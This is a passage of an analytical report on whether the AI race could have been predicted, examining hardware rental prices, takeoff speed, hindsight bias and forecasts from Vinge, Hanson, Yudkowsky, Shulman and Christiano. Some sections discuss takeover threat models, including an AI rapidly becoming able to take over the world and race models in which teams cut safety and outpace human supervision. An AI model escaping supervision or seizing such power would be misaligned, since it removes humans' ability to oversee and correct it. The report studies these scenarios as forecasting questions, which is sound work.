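# Whether the AI race was predictable: hardware prices, gradual progress and the appearance of a sudden takeoff

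## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The AI race is the competition between companies, and increasingly between governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best-known competitors. All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from GPUs, specialised chips housed in large data centres. Nvidia designs most of them, and companies can buy them or rent them by the hour.

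Some forecasters have argued that people could have predicted the AI race. Their reasoning is roughly that AI improves gradually, and as it improves, more customers will pay for it. Each developer hurries because it expects to lose business to rivals. Chip factories cannot expand as fast as demand grows, so hardware becomes more expensive, and anyone who follows the price gets a warning. But most people have little use for the systems until they are reliable, so a great deal then seems to change at once.

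A story like that can be half right. It contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. The race claim: developers would compete hard, moving faster or taking less care for fear of falling behind.
2. The price claim: AI hardware would become more expensive, early enough to serve as a warning.
3. The gradualness claim: capability would grow in small steps, and then in small steps that came faster.
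4. The surprise claim: people would nevertheless experience the change as sudden.

Personal computer makers competed fiercely for decades while their hardware got cheaper, so a race does not imply rising prices. Gradual progress does not imply surprise either, since many technologies have improved gradually without surprising anyone.

The race claim also has a weaker reading, that AI developers are hurrying, and a stronger one, that they are cutting corners on safety. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains how competition could lead to the second. Time spent making a system safe could have gone into making it more capable. A developer with a secure lead might still take that time, but one with a rival close behind accepts more risk. The rival responds in the same way, and the pressure mounts until each has either raised its tolerance for risk or dropped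 out. Carlsmith does not think competition has to end this way. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet drug safety has not generally collapsed, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market itself keep standards up. Evidence that AI developers are hurrying therefore supports only the weaker reading.

### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modestly useful to far more capable than people, with large effects on the world. Writers define its start and end differently. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures it from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, to when it could readily do 100%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic output instead. In his "slow takeoff", as quoted in *Distinguishing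 definitions of takeoff*, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

The speed of a takeoff is how long it takes, whatever endpoints are chosen, and its continuity depends on how large the steps are along the way. If a developer released a new system every week for a year, and each release closed one fifty-second of the gap between modestly useful and superhuman AI, the takeoff would be continuous but last only a year. Even assuming continuous progress, Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year and about 60% to one of under five years, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research and investment would be rising rapidly. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast, continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point next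 to it.

| | Small steps (continuous) | A large step (discontinuous) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Frequent releases, each slightly better, pass from modestly useful to superhuman within a year | One new method produces most of the gain within days |
| **Slow** | Each generation improves a little on the last for several decades | Long flat stretches, broken by an occasional leap |

The usual terms blur this. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people still use "slow" for something that might be faster than "fast", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The complaint is fair, since an economy that doubles in four years is growing at an unprecedented rate.

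Continuity also has competing definitions. Carlsmith calls a takeoff discontinuous if it goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. By that standard, progress that speeds up without any leap could count as discontinuous, and the gradualness claim would come close to contradicting itself. For the gradualness claim, continuity therefore has to be defined by the size of the step from one system to the next. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, offers continuity as a measure of "surprise", which depends on who was watching and what they expected. That definition is unsuitable here because it would make the surprise claim contradict the gradualness claim by definition.

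Gopal Sarma's *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines takeoff speed as the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, regardless of what people perceive in the world around them. What people perceive also depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from the laboratory into ordinary work. Davidson guessed that capability might go from his 20% mark to 100% in about three years, while actual use would take around ten years to rise by the equivalent amount if the systems were safe to deploy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that if progress in laboratories were fast but diffusion slow, outsiders would see little until a developer decided to release something. The release could then look like a sudden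 jump to outsiders even if the developer had seen gradual progress.

### Four measures of hardware cost

"The price of AI hardware" can mean at least four things. Total spending is the money that buyers hand over for chips in a given period. The purchase price is what one chip costs. The rental price is what it costs to use one chip for an hour. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. Here is an invented market in which they part company:

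| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip on sale | Older model, 1 unit of work an hour | Newer model, 2 units of work an hour |
| Chips sold in the year | 1 million | 2 million |
| Total spending | $25 billion | $80 billion |
| Purchase price of the best chip | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Purchase price per unit of hourly work | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Rent for the older model, per hour | $2.00 | $2.50 |

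Spending has more than tripled and the best chip costs 60% more, yet price-performance has improved, because a dollar buys 25% more computing than it did. Meanwhile, renting the older model costs 25% more for the same work, which can happen if the newer chips have a long waiting list. AI hardware is then getting cheaper for buyers who can get the new chip and more expensive for people who rent the old one.

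Real chips show the same pattern. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and does roughly 200 times the work, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Total spending on a chip can also rise while its price falls. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100, the standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, at $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024, while quarterly spending on the H100 and the related H200 rose from under $2 billion at the start of 2023 to almost $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024.

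Published price-performance figures are also incomplete. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling, and uses each chip's theoretical peak speed.

Rent has a looser connection to the purchase price than one might expect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study of the economics of running AI models, gives a formula for what a chip costs its owner per hour:

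hourly cost = P / (Y × 8,760) + (kW × PUE × E) + (P × m) / 8,760

P is the purchase price, Y the number of years over which the owner writes the chip off, and 8,760 the number of hours in a year. The middle term is the cost of electricity, which is the chip's power draw times an allowance for cooling and other overheads times the price of a kilowatt-hour. The last term is maintenance, at a yearly rate m. For example, a $30,000 chip might last three years, draw 0.7 kilowatts with an overhead factor of 1.4, and need maintenance costing 3% of its purchase price each year. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hourly cost is $1.14 for the purchase, $0.10 for electricity and $0.10 for maintenance, or about $1.34 in total. If the chip is idle 30% of the time, each useful hour costs about $1.92.

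The owner would like to charge more than $1.34, but when chips are plentiful may have to accept much less, because any rent above the running costs is better than none. When chips are scarce, the same machine might rent for $4. Of the four measures, rent responds most directly to current demand for computing, and the price claim makes most sense as a claim about the rent of one fixed model of chip.

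It is also the hardest of the four to observe. Two companies can rent identical capacity at very different rates without either knowing, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Short-term "spot" rates also differ from rates on long contracts. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* gives the example of Google, which reportedly agreed to pay about twice the spot rate for a large block of chips.

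Patel also explains why rents should track capability: better software makes the same chip worth more. If a system as good as a human software engineer could run on a single H100, that chip ought to rent for more than $250,000 a year, fifteen times the spot price when he wrote. He concedes that millions of extra engineers might lower the value of each one, though he doubts they would lower it by much. The general point would hold even if his figure were considerably off.

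Hardware prices also bear on the claim that progress is gradual. One standard argument for a sudden jump is that there could be a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap computing power that a new AI method could use at once. If every chip is in use and rental prices are rising, less idle computing power is available for a new method. Its developer could still outbid other users, so scarcity makes this kind of jump less likely but doesn't rule it out.

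### Prediction and hindsight

People tend to think an event was more foreseeable than it was once it has happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Postdiction* gives the example of President Nixon's visit to China, after which people overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of relations. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes three forms of the bias that can occur separately: people misremember their earlier judgement, feel that the outcome was bound to happen, or feel that they knew it all along. Judgements about an AI race are prone to all three, since the incentives look so plain in retrospect.

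Philosophers of science also distinguish prediction from accommodation. A theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified the fact when the theory was built, and accommodates it if somebody had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. *State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, reports considerable disagreement about how much more strongly, and why. Accommodation is a concern here because the gradualness and surprise claims can together fit almost any history unless someone measures capability and perception separately. If AI progress turns out smooth, a defender can cite that as support for the gradualness claim. If it turns out jerky, the defender can say that it only looked jerky and cite that as support for the surprise claim.

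A genuine prediction must be dated before the event and detailed enough to fail. Eric Barnes's *The paradox of predictivism* describes an imaginary psychic who makes a long and precise set of predictions about a stranger's future, all of which come true. They are impressive because they are numerous and precise. "You will face a challenge" would impress nobody, and "AI will become more important" is not much better. Even precise successes must be considered alongside the failures, because among hundreds of forecasters a few will be right by luck.

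Finally, the prediction has to differ from what rival views implied. People who expect a sudden jump can accept the race and surprise claims, and those who expect slow change throughout can accept small steps, though not the acceleration. The price claim is more distinctive, because a jump that runs on existing hardware would give no reason to expect rents to rise beforehand, and people ordinarily expect last year's technology to get cheaper. Before late 2025 most market observers expected H100 rents to fall considerably as newer chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so anyone who had forecast the 2026 rise would have run a real risk of being wrong.

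Patel raises the best-known precedent against his own argument. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of commodities would cost more by 1990, and lost because markets found ways to economise on scarce things. Patel thinks compute is different because its supply responds more slowly and it has fewer substitutes. He notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

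Forecasts can also help bring about what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. It became an industry timetable, and companies kept to it for fear of falling behind. A widely read forecast of an AI race could work the same way, in which case its coming true would be weaker evidence that the race would have happened anyway.

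### What would count against each claim

The best evidence for or against the race claim is how developers respond to each other. Large budgets alone will not settle it. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may spend heavily because it believes transformative AI is near, because it fears a rival will get there first, or because it has few better uses for the money. If developers learned that a competitor had pulled ahead and did not change their schedules, budgets or testing, that would count against even the weaker reading of the claim. If they sped up but kept their safety work intact, that would refute only the stronger reading.

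The price claim fails if the rental price of a given chip keeps falling through the years in which AI becomes useful. It also fails if the price rises only after AI's large effects are obvious to everyone, because the rise would then give no warning. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* mentions memory shortages as one thing pushing prices up, and speculative buying could do the same, so the claim also requires paid use of AI to grow alongside rental prices.

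The gradualness claim fails if a single new system advances a measure chosen beforehand by as much as the earlier trend would have in many years. One candidate measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Steady or slowing growth would be consistent with progress in small steps but not with acceleration. Release dates can mislead in either case, because a developer may have built several intermediate systems that the public never saw.

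Evidence against the surprise claim would be polls, investment plans and laws that shifted a little each year as the technology improved. Some groups may well have been more surprised than others. An engineer who tries every new model sees more gradual progress than a hospital manager who ignores them all until one can do the paperwork, so anyone making the claim has to specify who was surprised.

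## 1993 to 2014: early forecasts of a race and of a surprise

Forecasts of an AI race and of a surprise go back at least to Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working once greater-than-human minds were driving progress.

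Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent it. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that bans one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He applied the same reasoning to safety, arguing that a machine with rules strict enough to make it safe would be less capable than one without them, and that human competition would favour the dangerous version. Vinge therefore stated both readings of the race claim, that developers would hurry and that they would cut corners. But he gave little evidence for either. The only bans he mentioned come from fiction, and he did not discuss whether countries might agree on limits and check that others were keeping to them.

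He also expected people to see the Singularity coming. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Ideas would spread faster. He thought new ideas had once taken decades to enter the wider culture and now took about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Critics of machine intelligence would get good press for a while, but the prospect of it would then become commonplace. Yet he wrote that "when it finally happens it may still be a great surprise".

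Vinge thought that even the researchers might be surprised. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. A machine that could design better machines would then set off a runaway, and the human era might be over within a month or two, or a day or two. In his account the symptoms build up over years, but the capability jumps. This report concerns a different kind of surprise, in which capability grows in small steps and people still experience the change as sudden.

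Vinge expected roughly the opposite of the price claim. He thought developing the software would take many false starts, so superhuman AI would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand, most thought parity was ten to forty years away, and another minority suspected that computers fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If the last group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

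### The 2008 debate: gradual or sudden

Vinge left open whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008. Their posts and contributions from two guests make up *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

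Yudkowsky expected a sudden change because an AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the process that improves it. Evolution produced better animals, and human brains produced better technology, but the animals hardly changed how evolution works and the technology has hardly changed the brain. He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed k, the distance covered is x = kt, which grows linearly. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, then dx/dt = kx, and the distance would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky expected an AI too weak to improve itself to stay at roughly the same level, and one above some threshold to take off. In Hanson's paraphrase, a single computer might go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

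The equation doesn't prove that by itself, because an economy growing at 3% a year also satisfies it and takes 23 years to double. To justify expecting a large k, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI would think at the speed of transistors, and that evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each improvement in the human lineage. He called these analogies good for qualitative predictions at best.

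Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, which was about as close as anyone had come to Yudkowsky's scenario. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

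His own forecast concerned brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular scanned human brains. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Competition would be fierce and secrets would leak, so he did not expect the leading project to get much more than a year ahead. The first project to succeed would then need months or years to satisfy regulators and persuade customers. He was therefore forecasting a commercial race with no single winner, in which slow adoption would delay the effects.

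By the definitions used here, Hanson expected a takeoff that was continuous and possibly quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as comparing AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with change spread over decades, and Yudkowsky as expecting anything from a few hours to a few years. But Hanson also thought that emulations would push the whole economy into faster growth, and that within a few years it might shift to an even faster rate. His scenario now looks less plausible in one respect, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. The argument for gradual change remained, and Paul Christiano took it up a decade later.

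### Scarce computing or a hardware overhang

Both guests in the debate wrote about hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, considered the moment when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. From then on, he argued, a project would run short of computers before it ran short of experts. He let s stand for the research done so far, measured in researcher-years, h for the amount of hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

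ds/dt = h × e(s)

and e rises as s does, because research makes the emulations cheaper to run. For instance, suppose that doubling e takes 10,000 researcher-years. With hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers, the doubling takes about ten years. With hardware for a million, it takes less than four days. Everything depends on how much hardware a project can get hold of, and Shulman thought a government could simply hand over a large part of its country's server farms.

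Hanson replied that a project using its own emulations for research gives up whatever it could have earned by renting them out, so they cost the project more than they seem to. Shulman countered that a project with sole knowledge of a cost-effective design would get far more from each dollar of research than its rivals could. The disagreement also matters for hardware prices, because when computing is scarce, a developer that reserves machines for its own research gives up a lot of revenue and will do so only if it expects the research to be worth more.

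James Miller, an economist and the other guest, expected the first human-level system to be "wildly expensive", because better hardware can make up for worse software and people would build the system as soon as anyone could afford enough machines. He suggested that a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of computers at off-peak times for a thousand hours. The resulting system might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. But everyone would expect the cost to keep falling, so people would foresee the transformation years before it happened, and governments would spend trillions trying to win.

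Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, made a general argument about hardware, starting from a forecast that several AI researchers had made in some form. The forecast was that computing power exceeding the brain's would be cheap within several decades, that the software would follow within another two, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains what follows if the critics are right and if they are wrong.

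Suppose first that software is easy and hardware is the limit. Somebody will then build human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable machine can run it. That one system will take up nearly all of the machine's computing power, so more copies, or faster ones, will have to wait for more hardware. At the start, the intelligence explosion will therefore go no faster than Moore's Law or whatever has replaced it.

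If software is hard, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas, and it passes the level that a human-level system needs. When they find those ideas, this hardware overhang lets the developer immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version, so the change is sharp. An invented example shows the difference. In it, one human-level AI needs a million units of computing power, and the largest affordable machine reaches that size in 2040 and doubles every two years.

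| | Software ready in 2040 | Software ready in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest affordable machine | 1 million units | 1,024 million units |
| Copies it can run at once | 1 | 1,024 |
| Copies two years later, with no better software | 2 | 2,048 |

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would probably be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. They did not claim to know which was coming. Some of their evidence favoured the view that software was the limiting factor. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected a bottleneck that extra staff could not relieve, since 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 working for ten.

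Shulman and Sandberg's argument links gradual progress to scarce computing and a sudden jump to abundant computing. It is the closest argument in this period to the price claim, because people outbidding each other for existing chips while AI improved would suggest that hardware was limiting progress. But Shulman and Sandberg call computing scarce only in the sense that the first system uses all the computing its developer can afford. They expected the price of a given amount of computing to keep falling throughout, and they made no forecast about rents.

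Shulman's own 2008 equation also shows a gap in the hardware-limited half of the argument. The early explosion keeps pace with new hardware only if software efficiency stays constant. If the first systems can change their software so that each copy needs less computing power, e rises while h stays fixed, and the number of copies grows without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later developed this possibility, in which AI systems rapidly find better training methods or neural network designs and use them on existing hardware.

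### Why a small lead could be worth a great deal

Vinge had treated restraint as hopeless. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) addressed the same argument from people who thought regulation would fail because countries would compete to escape it. They sometimes cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so he set out to examine how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. In a later outline for a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control.

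They thought the main danger was a lead in the speed of research, rather than in drones or other automated weapons. A state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with its older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if AI made research twenty times faster, for example, a rival six months behind on the calendar would be ten years behind in technology. A gap that large might let the leader disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. Calendar gaps of six months or more are normal. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, although Soviet spies had penetrated the American project and British scientists had taken part in it. A government that distrusts its rivals, or wants to dominate them, therefore has a strong reason to hurry.

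A country in an AI race also has a reason to take risks. An AI accident could harm everyone, but most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner, so each country would bear only part of the harm from its haste. Shulman and Armstrong gave the example of adding computing power, which would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers. That would speed up research but make close human supervision impossible. They thought the countries least worried about the danger would be the most likely to take the lead.

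Shulman and Armstrong thought agreements would help, but that cheating would be difficult to detect. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every participating country, and a cheat who succeeded might become too powerful to punish. They were still less fatalistic than Vinge, because they thought the larger benefits of an agreement might outweigh the difficulties and that early AI systems might help enforce one.

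Hanson had already objected to this way of thinking in 2008. He complained that Shulman and Miller assumed everyone would behave as if in a total war, when a new technology that lowers costs usually spreads because its buyers profit from it. Miller had described the American and Chinese militaries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither took it. Hanson denied that there had to be a race to win. Whether he was right depends on how large and lasting a lead would be, and that depends on whether change is gradual or sudden. A lead could be worth permanent military supremacy in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, but only some extra profit if the technology improves in small steps and rivals catch up within a year.

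These writers were thinking mostly about states. A reader commenting on Shulman and Armstrong's outline asked whether a race between corporations should also be considered, and mentioned IBM. Hanson's commercial forecast was closer to the rivalry that became visible after 2015.

### A model of corner-cutting

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much caution competing teams would give up. Their model has n teams. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

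A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by being reckless. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

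Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, both start with caution of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its caution to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. An extra win is worth 0.8, because its AI would succeed with that probability and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains about 0.008. In the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 less likely to succeed, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its caution.

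Its rival reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from a further cut has shrunk to 0.005 and equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe. The general formula for the safety level is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

More information increases the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its caution at half that number, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its caution averages one-third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, it chooses a caution of 0.3, because if it chose more, its rival could overtake it and still have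 some chance of success. The average lead is one-third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

| Chance of disaster when µ = 1 | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest condition, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. In the model, the risk rises if developers later learn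 where they stand.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is a race, that finishing first matters enormously, and that caution always slows a team down. One reader of Armstrong and colleagues questioned the last assumption on the forum LessWrong, arguing that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. If so, a developer would keep some precautions out of self-interest. The model supports the stronger reading of the race claim only where safety work slows a team down.

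### Who had predicted what by 2014

By 2014 both camps had made their case in detail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, as *Superintelligence 6* outlines it, that AI would likely go from human level to far beyond it within minutes to years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicted a soft takeoff, with many parts of society adjusting to incremental advances, but didn't rule out a hard one. Its author kept revising it until 2019, so its wording is weaker evidence of what anyone predicted in 2014. Other people rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether. The philosopher Thorstad recounts that one expert panel was particularly hostile to it.

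| | Race | Rising hardware prices | Small steps | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, including less safety | No, expected ample hardware | No, expected a runaway | Yes, perhaps even for researchers |
| Hanson, 2008 | Yes, between companies | No | Yes, with faster growth | No, investors would anticipate it |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Not central to his case | No | No, expected a jump | Implied by the jump |
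| Miller, 2008 | Yes, between states | No, costly at first, then cheaper | Partly, through falling costs | No, people would see it coming |
| Shulman and Sandberg, 2010 | Only if the change is sudden | No, though computing is scarce if the change is gradual | Only if hardware is the limit | Only if software is the limit |
| Shulman and Armstrong | Yes, between states | No | No, expected an explosion | Not addressed |
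| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Assumed, with less safety as the result | No | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Of these claims, the race has the best record of being predicted in advance, and the people who predicted it disagreed about almost everything else. Nobody in the table predicted that a given chip would become more expensive to rent, or that progress in small steps would come as a surprise. Hanson and Miller expected change to build up through markets and thought that investors or the public would notice. Vinge and Sandberg expected surprise because they imagined a jump. Sandberg also thought the temptation to compromise on safety would be strongest in a sudden takeoff, when hardware would be plentiful, so a forecast that combined gradual progress, scarce chips and reckless competition would have differed from his.

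## 2017 to 2023: the dispute over whether weaker AI would change the world first

In 2018 Paul Christiano restated Hanson's case for gradual change in an essay on takeoff speeds, extending it from brain emulations to AI of any kind. Yudkowsky worked through the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and the two then argued about it for several days on a chat server. Carl Shulman joined in, as did Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy.

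Everyone in this dispute expected AI to transform the world eventually and worried about losing control of it. They disagreed about the last few years before that transformation. Some thought weaker systems would already have upended the economy by then, while others thought life would look fairly normal until somebody built the system that transformed the world.

### Christiano's argument

The argument has four steps:

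1. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody will be able to build a slightly weaker one.
2. The slightly weaker AI would be almost as useful. If the best system could make the world economy grow by 100% in a year, a predecessor might make it grow by 50%.
3. Developers and investors will see the profits coming, so somebody will build the weaker system and use it as soon as it is worth the cost.
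4. The world will therefore be changing fast, and visibly, before the most powerful AI exists.

Christiano supported the third step by considering a company that can raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion for a weaker AI that could still transform the world, and to earn enormous profits from it for those six months.

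He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Some system will be mediocre at improving AI before any system is great at it. He imagined AI output doubling every year while people do most of the research. AI would take over the research at about the point when it matched their speed, and the next doublings might take six months and then three. So progress could become extremely fast without any single system being far better than the last.

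Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was that world output would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. According to Astral Codex Ten, output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. Christiano was thinking of a few years. In Davidson's later model, as *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it, significantly superhuman AI arrives within a year of AI that can do every job.

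AI Impacts also checked the test against past growth by looking for times when the world economy doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The exceptions it found are ancient, and one of them probably falls between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Their age gives Christiano some support, but people took up farming in those millennia, so the exceptions may belong to the kind of transition that AI is supposed to be. Estimates of economic output from before the invention of writing are also very rough.

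Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and he called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical pattern he relied on. He also suspected that he had not understood the best reasons for expecting a sudden change, and he published the essay partly so that others would explain them. In 2021 he added that if AI was rebuilding the solar system by 2025, important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed.

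### Signs that nobody agrees on

Christiano thought people would be alarmed well before the end, because so much would already be happening. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when they were coughing. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

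Yudkowsky concluded that people wait for permission to act more than for evidence. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that nothing short of general AI itself would have this effect. There would be earlier signs, but people would always be able to dispute them.

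Some of Yudkowsky's evidence came from inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People further from the work had even less idea how close these inventions were. He argued that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two.

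He also thought AI researchers had no real model of the future to support their forecasts that human-level AI was far off. At one conference, after a panel had agreed that it was a long way off, he asked the panellists for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. He got silence, then two tentative answers. In a survey of 352 researchers, the combined forecast of those asked about occupations gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. For respondents asked about every task instead, the figure was 44 years.

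The inventors' forecasts are a selected sample, since people remember the confident forecasts that failed soonest. Yudkowsky conceded that some people had said "decades" when it was decades, but he claimed that nobody could tell at the time which forecasters were right. The survey supports this claim better than the anecdotes do, because a small change in wording moved the answer by 77 years.

The argument doesn't require a jump in capability, since people could watch one another and do nothing even while AI improved in small steps. Yudkowsky therefore made an early argument for the surprise claim, although he rejected the gradualness claim. His argument covers only whether people would agree on how near the end was. He allowed that, without such agreement, researchers might still become enthusiastic, funding might rise and some sceptics might be unnerved.

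Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time extremely powerful AI arrived. In 2021 Yudkowsky replied with the further example of Covid. The world was in a sense freaking out about it, he wrote, yet rich countries had stopped building vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. Shulman lost an even-odds bet that the United States would control the virus, but won one that it would approve and distribute vaccines at record speed because demand would be so high. These results suggest that governments can move quickly on something many people want to buy, but not that they will take precautions.

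### When a near miss is worth very little

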